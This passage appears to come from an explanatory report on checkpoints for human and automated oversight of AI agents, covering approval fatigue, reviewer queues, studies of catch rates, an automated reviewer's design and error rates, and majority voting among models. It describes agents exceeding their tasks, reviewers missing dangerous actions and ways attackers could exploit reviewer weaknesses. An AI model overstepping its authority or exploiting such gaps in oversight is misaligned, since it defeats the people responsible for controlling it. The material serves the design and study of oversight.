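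*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working system for scientific computing that limits permissions by location. By default, the agent may edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but it must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, where a change could alter the agent's own permissions. It must also ask before submitting a workflow, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine shell commands. A user can still choose an "autopilot" mode that removes all the prompts.

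Carefully written limits don't stop bad requests that people approve one at a time. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants wrote standing rules about what an agent could do without asking, had to ask about, or could never do. Of the 148 actions that went beyond the agent's proper task and still ran, participants had approved 133 when asked, and standing permissions allowed the other 15. But most of the rules in effect told the agent to ask, so standing permissions had few chances to allow overreach.

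### Two kinds of override

People use "override" to mean that a person either replaces the AI's proposal or forces through an action that the checkpoint has refused.

Suppose the agent proposes to pay an invoice of €3,200, but the clerk finds a credit note and pays €2,900 instead. This is the kind of override covered by the EU's AI Act, which requires, in a passage quoted in *SARC*, that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The override puts human judgement above the model's, and the corrected payment can still go through the usual checks.

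Forcing an action through removes a safeguard. A company may sometimes need to do it, because fixed rules can be wrong at a bad moment. Suppose that on a Friday afternoon the checkpoint refuses an €8,000 payment to a heating-fuel supplier because the supplier's bank details changed that morning, and the supplier won't deliver before the weekend without the money. Security engineers call the usual solution "break-glass" access, after the pane over a fire alarm. For the invented company, it could work like this:

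1. The accounts manager asks for an exception for this payment alone and gives a reason. The agent has no way to make such a request.
2. The finance director reads why the checkpoint refused the payment, phones the supplier on a number that was on file before the change, and signs or declines.
3. The software issues an approval for that amount and that account, which expires after one use or after 30 minutes.
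4. The software immediately notifies an auditor through a channel that neither signer can switch off.
5. On the next working day, someone who took no part reviews the payment and asks whether the rule or the decision was at fault.

The second signer matters because fraudsters often invent urgency, and the accounts manager is the person under pressure. If neither the director nor a named deputy can be reached, the payment waits. Waiting will occasionally be expensive, but if one person can grant an exception alone, exceptions will soon become the ordinary way to pay awkward invoices. If the company uses the emergency override ten times a month, the rule probably needs to change.

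*Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* accepts exceptions to policy if they are time-limited, approved in advance and logged. A company can't approve the details of an emergency in advance, but it can decide beforehand who may grant an exception and which actions will never qualify. In Raghav and colleagues' engine, an exception would need a higher priority than the rule it sets aside. Anyone who can write high-priority rules can therefore create exceptions, so writing those rules should also require two signatures.

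A stop button halts the whole system without deciding whether any particular action is good. One person should be able to press it alone, since a needless stop usually does less harm than a late one. It has to work outside the model, unlike the messages that Summer Yue sent to her email agent. It should also cancel unused approvals, or the payments they cover might go out after the stop.

Restarting deserves more caution than stopping. In an example from Raghav and colleagues, an agent at a gas terminal may stop a transfer by itself when validated sensors detect a leak, but only a control-room supervisor can approve the restart. Stopping also doesn't undo earlier actions. The "rollback" in the *Five-Plane* design runs compensating actions to reverse them, but according to its description, a sent email can't be unsent.

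### What a reviewer needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) draws on psychology, law and computer science to set out conditions for effective oversight. Overseers need relevant information that they can notice and interpret correctly. They also need the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and an intervention they can carry out in the time available. Without these, a company can make people responsible for preventing harm that they have no real power to prevent.

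For the change of bank details, the screen should first show the exact effect, including both account numbers and how much the company is due to pay this supplier in the next month. "Update supplier record" describes the same action but omits the €40,000 at stake.

Some of the evidence should come from sources other than the agent, because the agent's summary of a forged email will probably repeat the forgery. The company's software can retrieve the supplier's payment history directly, and the clerk can phone a number that was on file before the email arrived. The *Ten Criteria* paper recommends showing reviewers the system's inputs, its reasoning and the alternative options. The reasoning may reveal a mistake, but it is still the agent's account. The alternatives are more useful here, because if the clerk can keep the old account and delay the next payment by two days, they don't have to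 choose between risking fraud and leaving the supplier unpaid.

Time is easy to calculate and easy to ignore. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states the condition for real review as

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*,

where *V* is the number of items, *L* is the time that a proper review of one item takes, and *C* is the reviewer time available. A clerk with two hours a day and four minutes per request can review 30 requests. If 40 arrive, the clerk has three-quarters of the time required, so either ten requests go unread or each gets three minutes.

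The clerk must also be free to say no. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward quick acceptance of an AI system's output over critical review. The screen's design can have a similar effect if approval takes one click but refusal requires a written explanation. The company could ask for a short reason in both cases, and it should not count a refusal against the clerk when the request turns out to have been honest.

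### When a second approver helps

Suppose each of two reviewers catches 60% of wrong proposals. If their mistakes are independent, both miss a wrong proposal 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so together they catch 84%. If the second reviewer approves whatever the first has approved, the pair still catches only 60%. Each reviewer may also read less carefully because the other is there. If that lowers each catch rate to 40% and their mistakes are still independent, the pair catches 64%, only slightly more than one careful reviewer would catch alone.

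In the earlier invented example, 0.5% of proposals are wrong, a bad change of bank details costs €40,000, and a review costs €10. An independent second review of a change of bank details then prevents another €48 of expected loss. If both reviewers check less carefully, the second review prevents only another €8, which is less than it costs. For large payments, even an independent second review prevents only €9.60, also less than it costs.

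When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, documenting each person's role revealed that two designated overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. The *Ten Criteria* paper requires a second clinician to review certain high-risk drug changes independently before signing. The company can keep a second review independent by hiding the first decision until the second person has answered, and by not pairing a clerk with their own manager. Giving the two people different evidence also helps. Two clerks who read the same forged email may make the same mistake even if neither influences the other. They probably won't if one reads the email and the other phones the supplier.

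### When nobody answers

A request can also meet with silence, and the software needs a rule for that.

| If no answer comes | Reason for it | Reason against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Nothing happens without a decision, and no work is lost | Old requests pile up and their facts go out of date |
| Cancel | The outcome is clear and safe for most actions | Honest work fails, and the agent may simply ask again |
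| Escalate | Somebody with more authority learns of the delay | That person may be just as busy |
| Proceed | Urgent work continues | An attacker can win by waiting, or by flooding the reviewer |

Published designs differ on what happens when no one answers an approval request. OpenAI's kit pauses the run until someone approves or rejects the action. In the design by Raghav and colleagues, who all work for a company that sells agent software, an approved action continues and a rejected one ends. A request that times out either ends or stays on hold, depending on how the organisation has configured the engine. Their sample policies for databases, bank accounts and the gas terminal name the role that must approve but set no deadline, and none of their nine tests of the engine's decisions included a timeout.

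*SARC* treats an unanswered request as refused. In its main example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to 600 seconds for a procurement manager's decision, and the software denies it if none arrives. In the published algorithm, the agent makes a new plan after an actual refusal, but a timeout ends the entire run, so one unanswered request could also stop unrelated work.

More dangerously, the *Five-Plane* design lets a paused action resume once an optional time limit has passed, whereas an escalated action resumes only after a response. If a developer used a timed pause for human approval, the action could go ahead without anyone approving it, though later checks may still catch it.

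If an action needs approval, it is hard to justify letting the agent proceed because nobody has answered. If stopping a gas leak is more urgent than getting permission, the company should allow the agent to do it without asking, as the gas-terminal policy does. For the change of bank details, a sensible rule might be to escalate the request after four hours without an answer and cancel it after two working days. Escalation should not restart the two-day clock, or the request could pass between managers indefinitely.

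### One reviewer, 15 requests an hour

Silence often means only that the reviewer is still working through earlier requests. Suppose one reviewer handles 15 requests an hour, or one every four minutes on average. If λ requests arrive per hour at random times, the average time from request to decision, in hours, is

1/(15 − λ).

| Requests per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision |
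|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 6 minutes |
| 9 | 60% | 10 minutes |
| 12 | 80% | 20 minutes |
| 14 | 93% | 1 hour |
| 14.5 | 97% | 2 hours |

Raising the load from 12 requests an hour to 14 triples the delay, because a reviewer with little spare time cannot catch up after a busy spell before the next one begins. At 15 requests an hour or more, the backlog grows without limit.

The formula is a special case of one in *SARC* that gives the average wait before a review starts for any number of reviewers. With one reviewer, a new request waits whenever the reviewer is busy, which is λ/15 of the time. The average wait is (λ/15)/(15 − λ) hours, and adding 1/15 of an hour for the review itself gives 1/(15 − λ).

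This calculation gives a long-run average. It assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that review times follow an exponential distribution (many short reviews and a few long ones), that the reviewer never takes a break, and that no request expires. An agent that submits 15 payments together at nine o'clock breaks the first assumption and makes the delays longer. Review times that vary less make the delays shorter. *Queue & AI* (2026) models human review as a queue in which review times can follow any pattern. If every review took exactly four minutes, the average would be 12 minutes at 12 requests an hour and 32 minutes at 14.

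Requests sent back for more information add to the reviewer's workload when they return. If one decision in five sends a request back, 12 new requests an hour require 15 decisions an hour, and a reviewer who can't make more than 15 never catches up.

With a short deadline, the software refuses requests that the reviewer doesn't answer in time. If 12 requests arrived each hour, were handled in order and never expired, about 61% would take longer than the ten minutes allowed in *SARC*. Expiry would shorten the queue and reduce that share, but the software would still refuse many purchases only because the reviewer was busy. One remedy in *SARC* is to tighten the rule so that it escalates earlier. According to the paper, this sends more requests to the reviewer, which would make the queue longer.

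A second reviewer who shares the queue helps far more. At 14 requests an hour, the average time falls from an hour to about five minutes. If both people must approve every request, one after the other, the average rises to two hours instead, which is another reason to save dual approval for the few actions that justify it.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking how long requests have been waiting and how many are approved per hour. When the load passes the limit, the company should slow requests down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. Otherwise the reviewer may cope by reading faster. At 14 requests an hour, spending two minutes on each instead of four cuts the average delay from an hour to less than four minutes. Waiting times don't measure the quality of review, however, and *Oversight Has a Capacity*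 (2026) warns that a reviewer facing a long stream of routine requests may approve the dangerous one among them.

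## How often reviewers catch dangerous actions

A reviewer with enough time and full authority to refuse may still approve a dangerous action. In August 2026 Anthropic published a large experiment on how often this happens when a coding agent asks for permission. People approved the dangerous command about six times in seven.

### One dangerous prompt per session

Anthropic used a research vendor to hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with those of auto mode, the Claude Code setting in which a model,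 instead of the user, reviews the agent's actions.

The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported that the automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that the automated reviewer allowed.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
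| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both a tester and the model, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Adding a person therefore raises the catch rate by about half a percentage point. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the model missed. They would have caught about 16, or 13.6%, if their mistakes had been independent of the model's, so they did even worse than usual on the commands where a second check would have helped. The half-point gain assumes that testers would have read as carefully if they had known a model was also checking.

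Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The automated reviewer's catch rate stayed flat. For the hypothetical invoice company, reviewing a change of bank details breaks even at a catch rate of 5%. Approval fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because even testers who had seen few prompts approved about five dangerous commands in six. Part of the decline may also come from differences between testers, because those who click quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic does not explain how the vendor chose the moment for the swap.

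### What the experiment leaves open

With 1,053 testers, sampling error alone would put the true rate between about 12% and 16%, so chance is a minor concern. The design raises larger doubts because Anthropic sells Claude Code, commissioned the comparison itself, and published the result to justify a new default.

The testers had no project of their own to lose, so they had less reason to read the prompt than a developer whose own database is at stake or a clerk who would have to explain a missing €40,000. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual. It is hard to tell which effect was stronger.

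The swap may also have favoured the model. A dangerous command inserted into an unrelated task has nothing to do with what the user asked for, so a reviewer that compares each command with the request should spot it easily. Real overreach tends to arise from the task itself, as when an agent told to tidy up some files deletes too many.

The experiment also gives no false alarm rate. A reviewer that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands but would have been useless. Anthropic has published a false alarm rate for auto mode from a different test, but not for these testers.

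Most importantly for the choice of checkpoints, the prompts were the kind that interrupt a programmer dozens of times a day. The 13.6% figure is therefore good evidence against relying on people to screen a stream of shell commands. It is little evidence about rarer and more careful checks, such as those by a clerk who gets one request a day to change a supplier's bank details, sees both account numbers and has to phone the supplier.

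Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Serious harm meant anything at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also depend on which sessions get flagged. If the safety systems flag harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, auto mode will look safer than it is.

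### Approving 97% of prompts and rejecting 39% of plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the same post. An earlier Anthropic post reported 93%. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people have stopped reading the prompts, though these figures are often cited as proof. If one prompt in 200 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% of prompts. The experiment is much better evidence because the vendor knew the right answer to the prompt it had swapped.

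By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. This suggests that people engage more with plans, plausibly because they see a plan once, in ordinary language, and already have opinions about its subject. They see raw shell commands in the middle of other work, and these may be hard to read even for a programmer.

That doesn't mean people review plans better, because a user may reject a safe plan for using the wrong software library, or because seeing it made them realise what they wanted. If one plan in 100 would send customer records to an outsider, knowing that users reject 39 of the 100 doesn't tell us whether they reject that one. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that involving users in planning does not produce an appropriate level of trust. To find out whether people review plans better,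 someone would have to slip a dangerous step into a plan, as the vendor did with the commands, and count how many people object.

### Results from other studies

Independent researchers have found higher catch rates than Anthropic did, though still far from reassuring ones.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the visible checks did not detect. Participants knew these checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the solution four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. An operator would therefore learn more from the time a reviewer spent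 than from the reviewer's stated confidence.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies actions that look harmless on their own. In one example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a file from the raw invoice rows, then asks permission to send it to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, and only the agent's earlier actions reveal the problem. Volunteers approved 66 of the 120 unsafe requests shown in an ordinary approval prompt.

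The third study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had participants with no software background. One group wrote standing rules, and another group of 34 people had to decide whether to approve each action in a simulated day. The second group blocked about 60% of the actions that went beyond the agent's task. These actions were mild, such as adding $12 of travel insurance or reading private messages, and had no real consequences.

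| Study | Share of cases that were bad | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, dangerous commands | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, hidden defects | A third | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | Half | 45% |
| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, every action approved | 7 in 18 | 60% |

The tasks differ too much for a fair ranking, but in all three independent studies at least a third of the cases were bad, and people who often find problems have good reason to keep looking. The hypothetical clerk, by contrast, sees one bad change of bank details in about 200 working days. The higher catch rates in the table therefore probably overstate how well a reviewer would do when almost every case is fine.

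Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in real work. In *Habituation at the Gate*, they followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell from 1.01 in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same months, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. However, the agents' code may have improved, which would justify approving more of it. Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly.

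Developers who carefully review the code their agents write don't necessarily review the agents' actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who had not (43%). The data are self-reported and can't establish causes, but they give little support to the idea that awareness training would fix the problem.

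Supervision can also help. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) compared people who used manipulative websites themselves with people who oversaw an agent using them. Hossain and colleagues describe the result as mixed, since overseeing an agent helped people avoid the manipulation but narrowed their attention and added to their mental load. But when the agent itself was compromised, only 8.6% of the 303 participants in *Are You Sure?* by Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) noticed that it was misleading them.

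### An older problem

Psychologists studied these failures long before AI agents existed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. In aviation and similar work, this bias led people to act on wrong advice (errors of commission) and to overlook problems that the system failed to flag (errors of omission). A clerk who approves a forged change of bank details because the agent proposed it makes an error of commission. A clerk who stops checking payments because the software has raised no warning risks an error of omission.

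Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research from aviation, medicine and the military in 2010. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they traced both complacency and bias to how people divide limited attention. If that is right, a reviewer who has to write code and approve commands at the same time will neglect one task, probably the approvals.

Explanations have done less than hoped to keep reviewers from following bad AI recommendations. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Showing the clinicians a visual explanation of the AI's output did not remove the effect.

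People don't always defer to machines, though. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. But advice differs from a permission prompt because someone who receives advice still has to make a decision, while someone who receives a prompt can get back to work with a single click.

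### How the automated reviewer decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes a sequence that saves slow review for the few actions that seem to need it:

1. Allowlist. Tools that only read or search run at once, as do actions that the user's narrow standing rules permit. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review.
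2. Project edits. Changes to files inside the project also run without review, since the user can inspect and reverse them later.
3. Fast filter. Shell commands, web requests and everything else go to a model that answers only yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt.
4. Second look. If the filter objects, the model goes over the same material again and reasons about it before giving a final answer.

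The reviewing model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the web pages and files the agent has read, which might contain an attacker's instructions. Anthropic also tried showing the reviewer everything, but it did worse on real cases of overreach. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

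This choice has a drawback, as the invented change of bank details shows. A reviewer built this way would see an instruction to process the day's invoices, followed by a call that changes supplier 218's account to the one ending in 9082. It would not see the email. A clerk could phone the supplier to tell an honest request from a forged one, but the two would look identical to this reviewer. It would have to allow both or block both, and would probably block both, because its rules treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

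After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the software stops the agent and asks the user how to proceed. If no user is present, the software ends the session.

### Its error rates

Anthropic tested the March version on 10,000 real tool calls from its own employees' use of Claude Code. The fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls, and the second look reduced this to 0.4%. The reviewer missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is roughly 9% to 30%.

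The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed, which the reviewer may be worse at catching. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic has since given the reviewer more information about its surroundings, partly because outside attack tests had found weaknesses, so the March rates may not apply to the current version.

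Even when the false alarm rate is low, most blocked actions can be harmless. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Among 10,000 actions, the reviewer would stop about eight of the ten dangerous ones and about 40 harmless ones, so five blocks in six would be mistakes. This is tolerable if the agent can try another way, but a person who had to judge every block would soon get into the habit of overruling them.

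Any reviewer that judges a command by its text can also misjudge what the command will do. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a command that clears out old build files. It deletes only those files in one project but deletes the source code in another, because it runs instructions stored in a separate file. Their system, Caper, takes a snapshot, runs the command in a sealed environment and shows an automated reviewer what changed. If the reviewer objects, Caper restores the snapshot.

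On tasks where a tool concealed the harm, harm occurred 7.8% of the time with Caper and at least 35.3% of the time with each of six existing systems. One of the six was auto mode with an OpenAI model as the reviewer, so the comparison does not measure Anthropic's own reviewer. Caper also depends on being able to undo the trial run. It could try an edit on a copy of the supplier database, but it could not reverse a bank transfer by restoring a snapshot.

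### When a model makes the decision

In auto mode, the pause is still a structural control on the agent, but the review depends on a second model's disposition to read requests cautiously rather than on the user's willingness to read the prompt. For frequent coding commands, relying on the model seems much better.

Human and model reviewers fail differently, though. Users have different habits, so some will refuse a command that others would approve. A single model has the same weaknesses in every session at every company, so an attacker who finds one can exploit it repeatedly. Checks on work passed between agents use the same kind of model, so they may share those weaknesses.

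People still decide which systems the automated reviewer should trust and which actions it must always block, and they receive the requests that reach the fallback. For most other actions, they are on the loop at best. If Liu is right that only people and the institutions they govern can bear responsibility for irreversible harm, an operator who turns on auto mode is still responsible for the decisions they delegate to it.

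This kind of delegation is becoming normal. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that from the following week it would also be the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on those plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a third-party guide, lists it as the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan by 12 November. Sessions without a user present, programs built with Anthropic's agent kit and a configuration for US health data still started in manual mode. Anthropic's published safety data come from Claude Code, where programmers can reverse many mistakes, so the data are weaker support for the same default in other apps.

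Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems customers depend on) themselves instead of leaving them to auto mode. Its March post adds that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reads every request. This advice is sensible, but it relies on people reading a few serious requests far more carefully than the testers read their prompts, and companies that follow it need some way to ensure that they do.

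### Can human review be improved?

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in their answers to a US government consultation. The obvious remedy is to ask for approval less often, for example by letting an agent act freely inside a sandbox, a sealed-off area where it can do little damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* reports that, by Anthropic's account, this reduced Claude Code's approval prompts by 84%.

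*Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates the effect on safety. Its reviewer is perfect for the first 25 requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, to a minimum of 20%. When the software sent this reviewer all 125 actions in the test set, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64%, the figure fell to 42%, even though some dangerous actions skipped review. The result depends on the assumed rate of fatigue, which nobody has measured for this kind of work. The assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect is also far too generous, since Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% even early in a session. If that pattern holds elsewhere, cutting the number of requests might raise a catch rate from 5% to 17%, but not to 60%.

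In one group of the experiment with non-programmers, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. These participants still approved 46% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action. Asking less often saves time and may slow fatigue, but the remaining requests need an additional safeguard.

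Planted test cases are more promising, but there is less evidence for them. The company would occasionally insert a fake bad request, make sure it could never run, and tell the clerk afterwards whether they had caught it. One fake change of bank details every two weeks would give the clerk about 20 planted cases for every real bad request. The company could also use planted cases to measure the catch rate when it audits a checkpoint.

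The nearest evidence on whether they keep people alert comes from Dissanayake and colleagues, whose participants sometimes saw the agent fail visibly. Participants found 12 of 24 hidden defects on tasks that came straight after such a failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks involved just six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain, but it suggests that alertness fades quickly after a failure. The effect of feedback may last longer. Participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects before seeing how their first three solutions had done and 18 of 35 afterward, although practice may account for part of that gain.

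Showing reviewers better evidence on the approval screen is the best-supported way to help them catch dangerous actions. Hossain and colleagues gave each of four groups of 20 volunteers a different approval screen. The facts on the screen came from a recorder outside the agent.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
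| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the overall consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Arranging them around the consequence seems to have helped further, but after statistical adjustment the difference could range from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to four points more. The analysis was exploratory, and half of all requests were unsafe, which would make reviewers more alert. The better screen also takes about 17 seconds longer per decision than the short description. That adds nearly an hour over 200 coding prompts, but less than a minute and a half over the invoice company's five daily reviews.

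Ordinary prompts fall well short of this standard. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weaknesses in user review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, for example naming a script without showing what it would do.

A clearer display doesn't guarantee better decisions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a redesigned summary of an agent's work on 12 people. Participants found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, so an account of that process may reassure reviewers without making them more accurate.

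Another approach is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's proposal. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), earlier research found that this reduces over-reliance. At the invoice company, the clerk could phone the supplier for the account number and type it in before the screen shows the agent's version. The software would approve the change only if the two numbers matched. A clerk who had stopped paying attention could no longer approve the change just by clicking, because they would not have the number. They could still copy the number from the email instead of calling, so the company should keep the email off that screen and out of the clerk's inbox.

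Rotation is the least tested of the remedies. Yu and colleagues recommend limiting how much of the agents' code any one person reviews and inspecting long runs of approvals a second time, but they tried neither. In their data, reviewers who became more approving of one agent's code tended to become more approving of other agents' code, so moving a reviewer from one agent to another may not restore their attention. Bringing in people who rarely review any agent might work better, but they may know less about the work and could easily miss something that a bored but experienced reviewer would recognise. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed about 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, though the groups had only six and seven people.

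## Checkpoints in workflows with several models

A company that doubts its reviewer can also ask additional AI models for their opinions before the reviewer decides, as in Puglisi's method. Other companies have several models do the work itself, with an orchestrator agent assigning parts of a task to subagents. The main danger with advisory models is that they agree on a mistake, while with subagents it is that one of them acts on permission nobody gave.

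### Three votes out of five

Puglisi puts a question to five chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. If at least three independently reach the same answer, it becomes a preliminary finding for a person to review. The "navigator" role preserves the minority view. When models contradict each other, another model breaks the tie, usually Perplexity for questions of fact and Grok for questions that depend on current events. Anything still unsettled goes to a person.

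For the hypothetical change to supplier 218's bank details, four models might judge the email genuine while the fifth notices a misspelt web address. The clerk would receive the four-to-one finding and the objection, which is useful because it gives the clerk something to check. The tiebreaker is less useful because Perplexity and Grok are also among the five voters. If they have already voted, using one of them as the tiebreaker gives an existing opinion extra weight.

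Puglisi's trial used a single prompt, asking all five models for a white paper of at least 20 pages. Claude, Grok and Gemini wrote 3,800 to 5,100 words each. ChatGPT and Perplexity wrote 1,200 to 1,300, despite an instruction not to summarise. Puglisi merged the drafts, cutting 14,657 words to 9,790, and reports a "33% efficiency improvement". That figure is the reduction in length and doesn't measure hours saved or errors removed.

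Puglisi considers the merged paper better than any of the five drafts. He may be right, but the trial had no control group. To show that using five models helped, a second editor would have to spend the same time improving one model's draft, and someone who didn't know which paper was which would have to count the errors in both. The comparison would also have to be repeated with many prompts, because one prompt can happen to suit one model. Puglisi acknowledges the sample of one and proposes a similar comparison. The trial also did not test the voting rule, because the models produced drafts to merge rather than answers to vote on.

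Puglisi's practice logs cover more than 900 cases. Based on them, he claims that research took 25% to 40% less time and that drafts contained 30% fewer hallucinated claims, meaning facts he could not trace after checking two sources. Elsewhere in the same white paper, he attributes the 30% estimate to feedback from AI systems, some of which gave numerical scores and others academic grades. Chatbots therefore seem to have helped evaluate a method designed for using them. There was also no control group, and Puglisi's skill and the models probably improved while he kept the logs.

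### What agreement is worth

Suppose five models each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is wrong when three, four or five of them err. There are ten ways to choose three models out of five and five ways to choose four, so the chance is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001 ≈ 0.86%.

Now suppose that half of each model's errors come from a shared cause, such as a forgery good enough to fool all five. The shared cause misleads every model in 5% of cases. In the other 95%, each model errs separately with a probability of 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, which keeps its total error rate at 10%. Three or more of them then err together by chance in about 0.13% of those cases. The majority is wrong in

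0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0013 ≈ 5.1%

of all cases. Every model is exactly as accurate as before, yet the majority errs six times as often. Adding more models can't bring the rate below 5%.

| Five models, each wrong 10% of the time | Independent errors | Half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Majority wrong | 0.86% | 5.1% |
| All five wrong | 0.001% | 5.0% |
| Share of unanimous answers that are wrong | 0.002% | 6.5% |

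When models share errors, nearly all the majority's mistakes are unanimous, so a rule that records dissent or calls in a person when the models disagree would miss almost all of them. Puglisi anticipates this and asks the navigator to watch for agreement that comes from biases in shared training data. But if the navigator is a model, whatever caused the shared errors may mislead it too.

### How often models make the same mistake

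The value of a vote therefore depends on how often real models make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would probably agree more often than random guessers, but shared errors weaken the vote whatever their cause. Models from the same developer had the most similar errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different developers, so using better models may not make agreement more informative.

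Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel is worth. If *k* judges make errors with an average correlation of *r* (0 for unrelated errors, 1 for identical ones), the panel is worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

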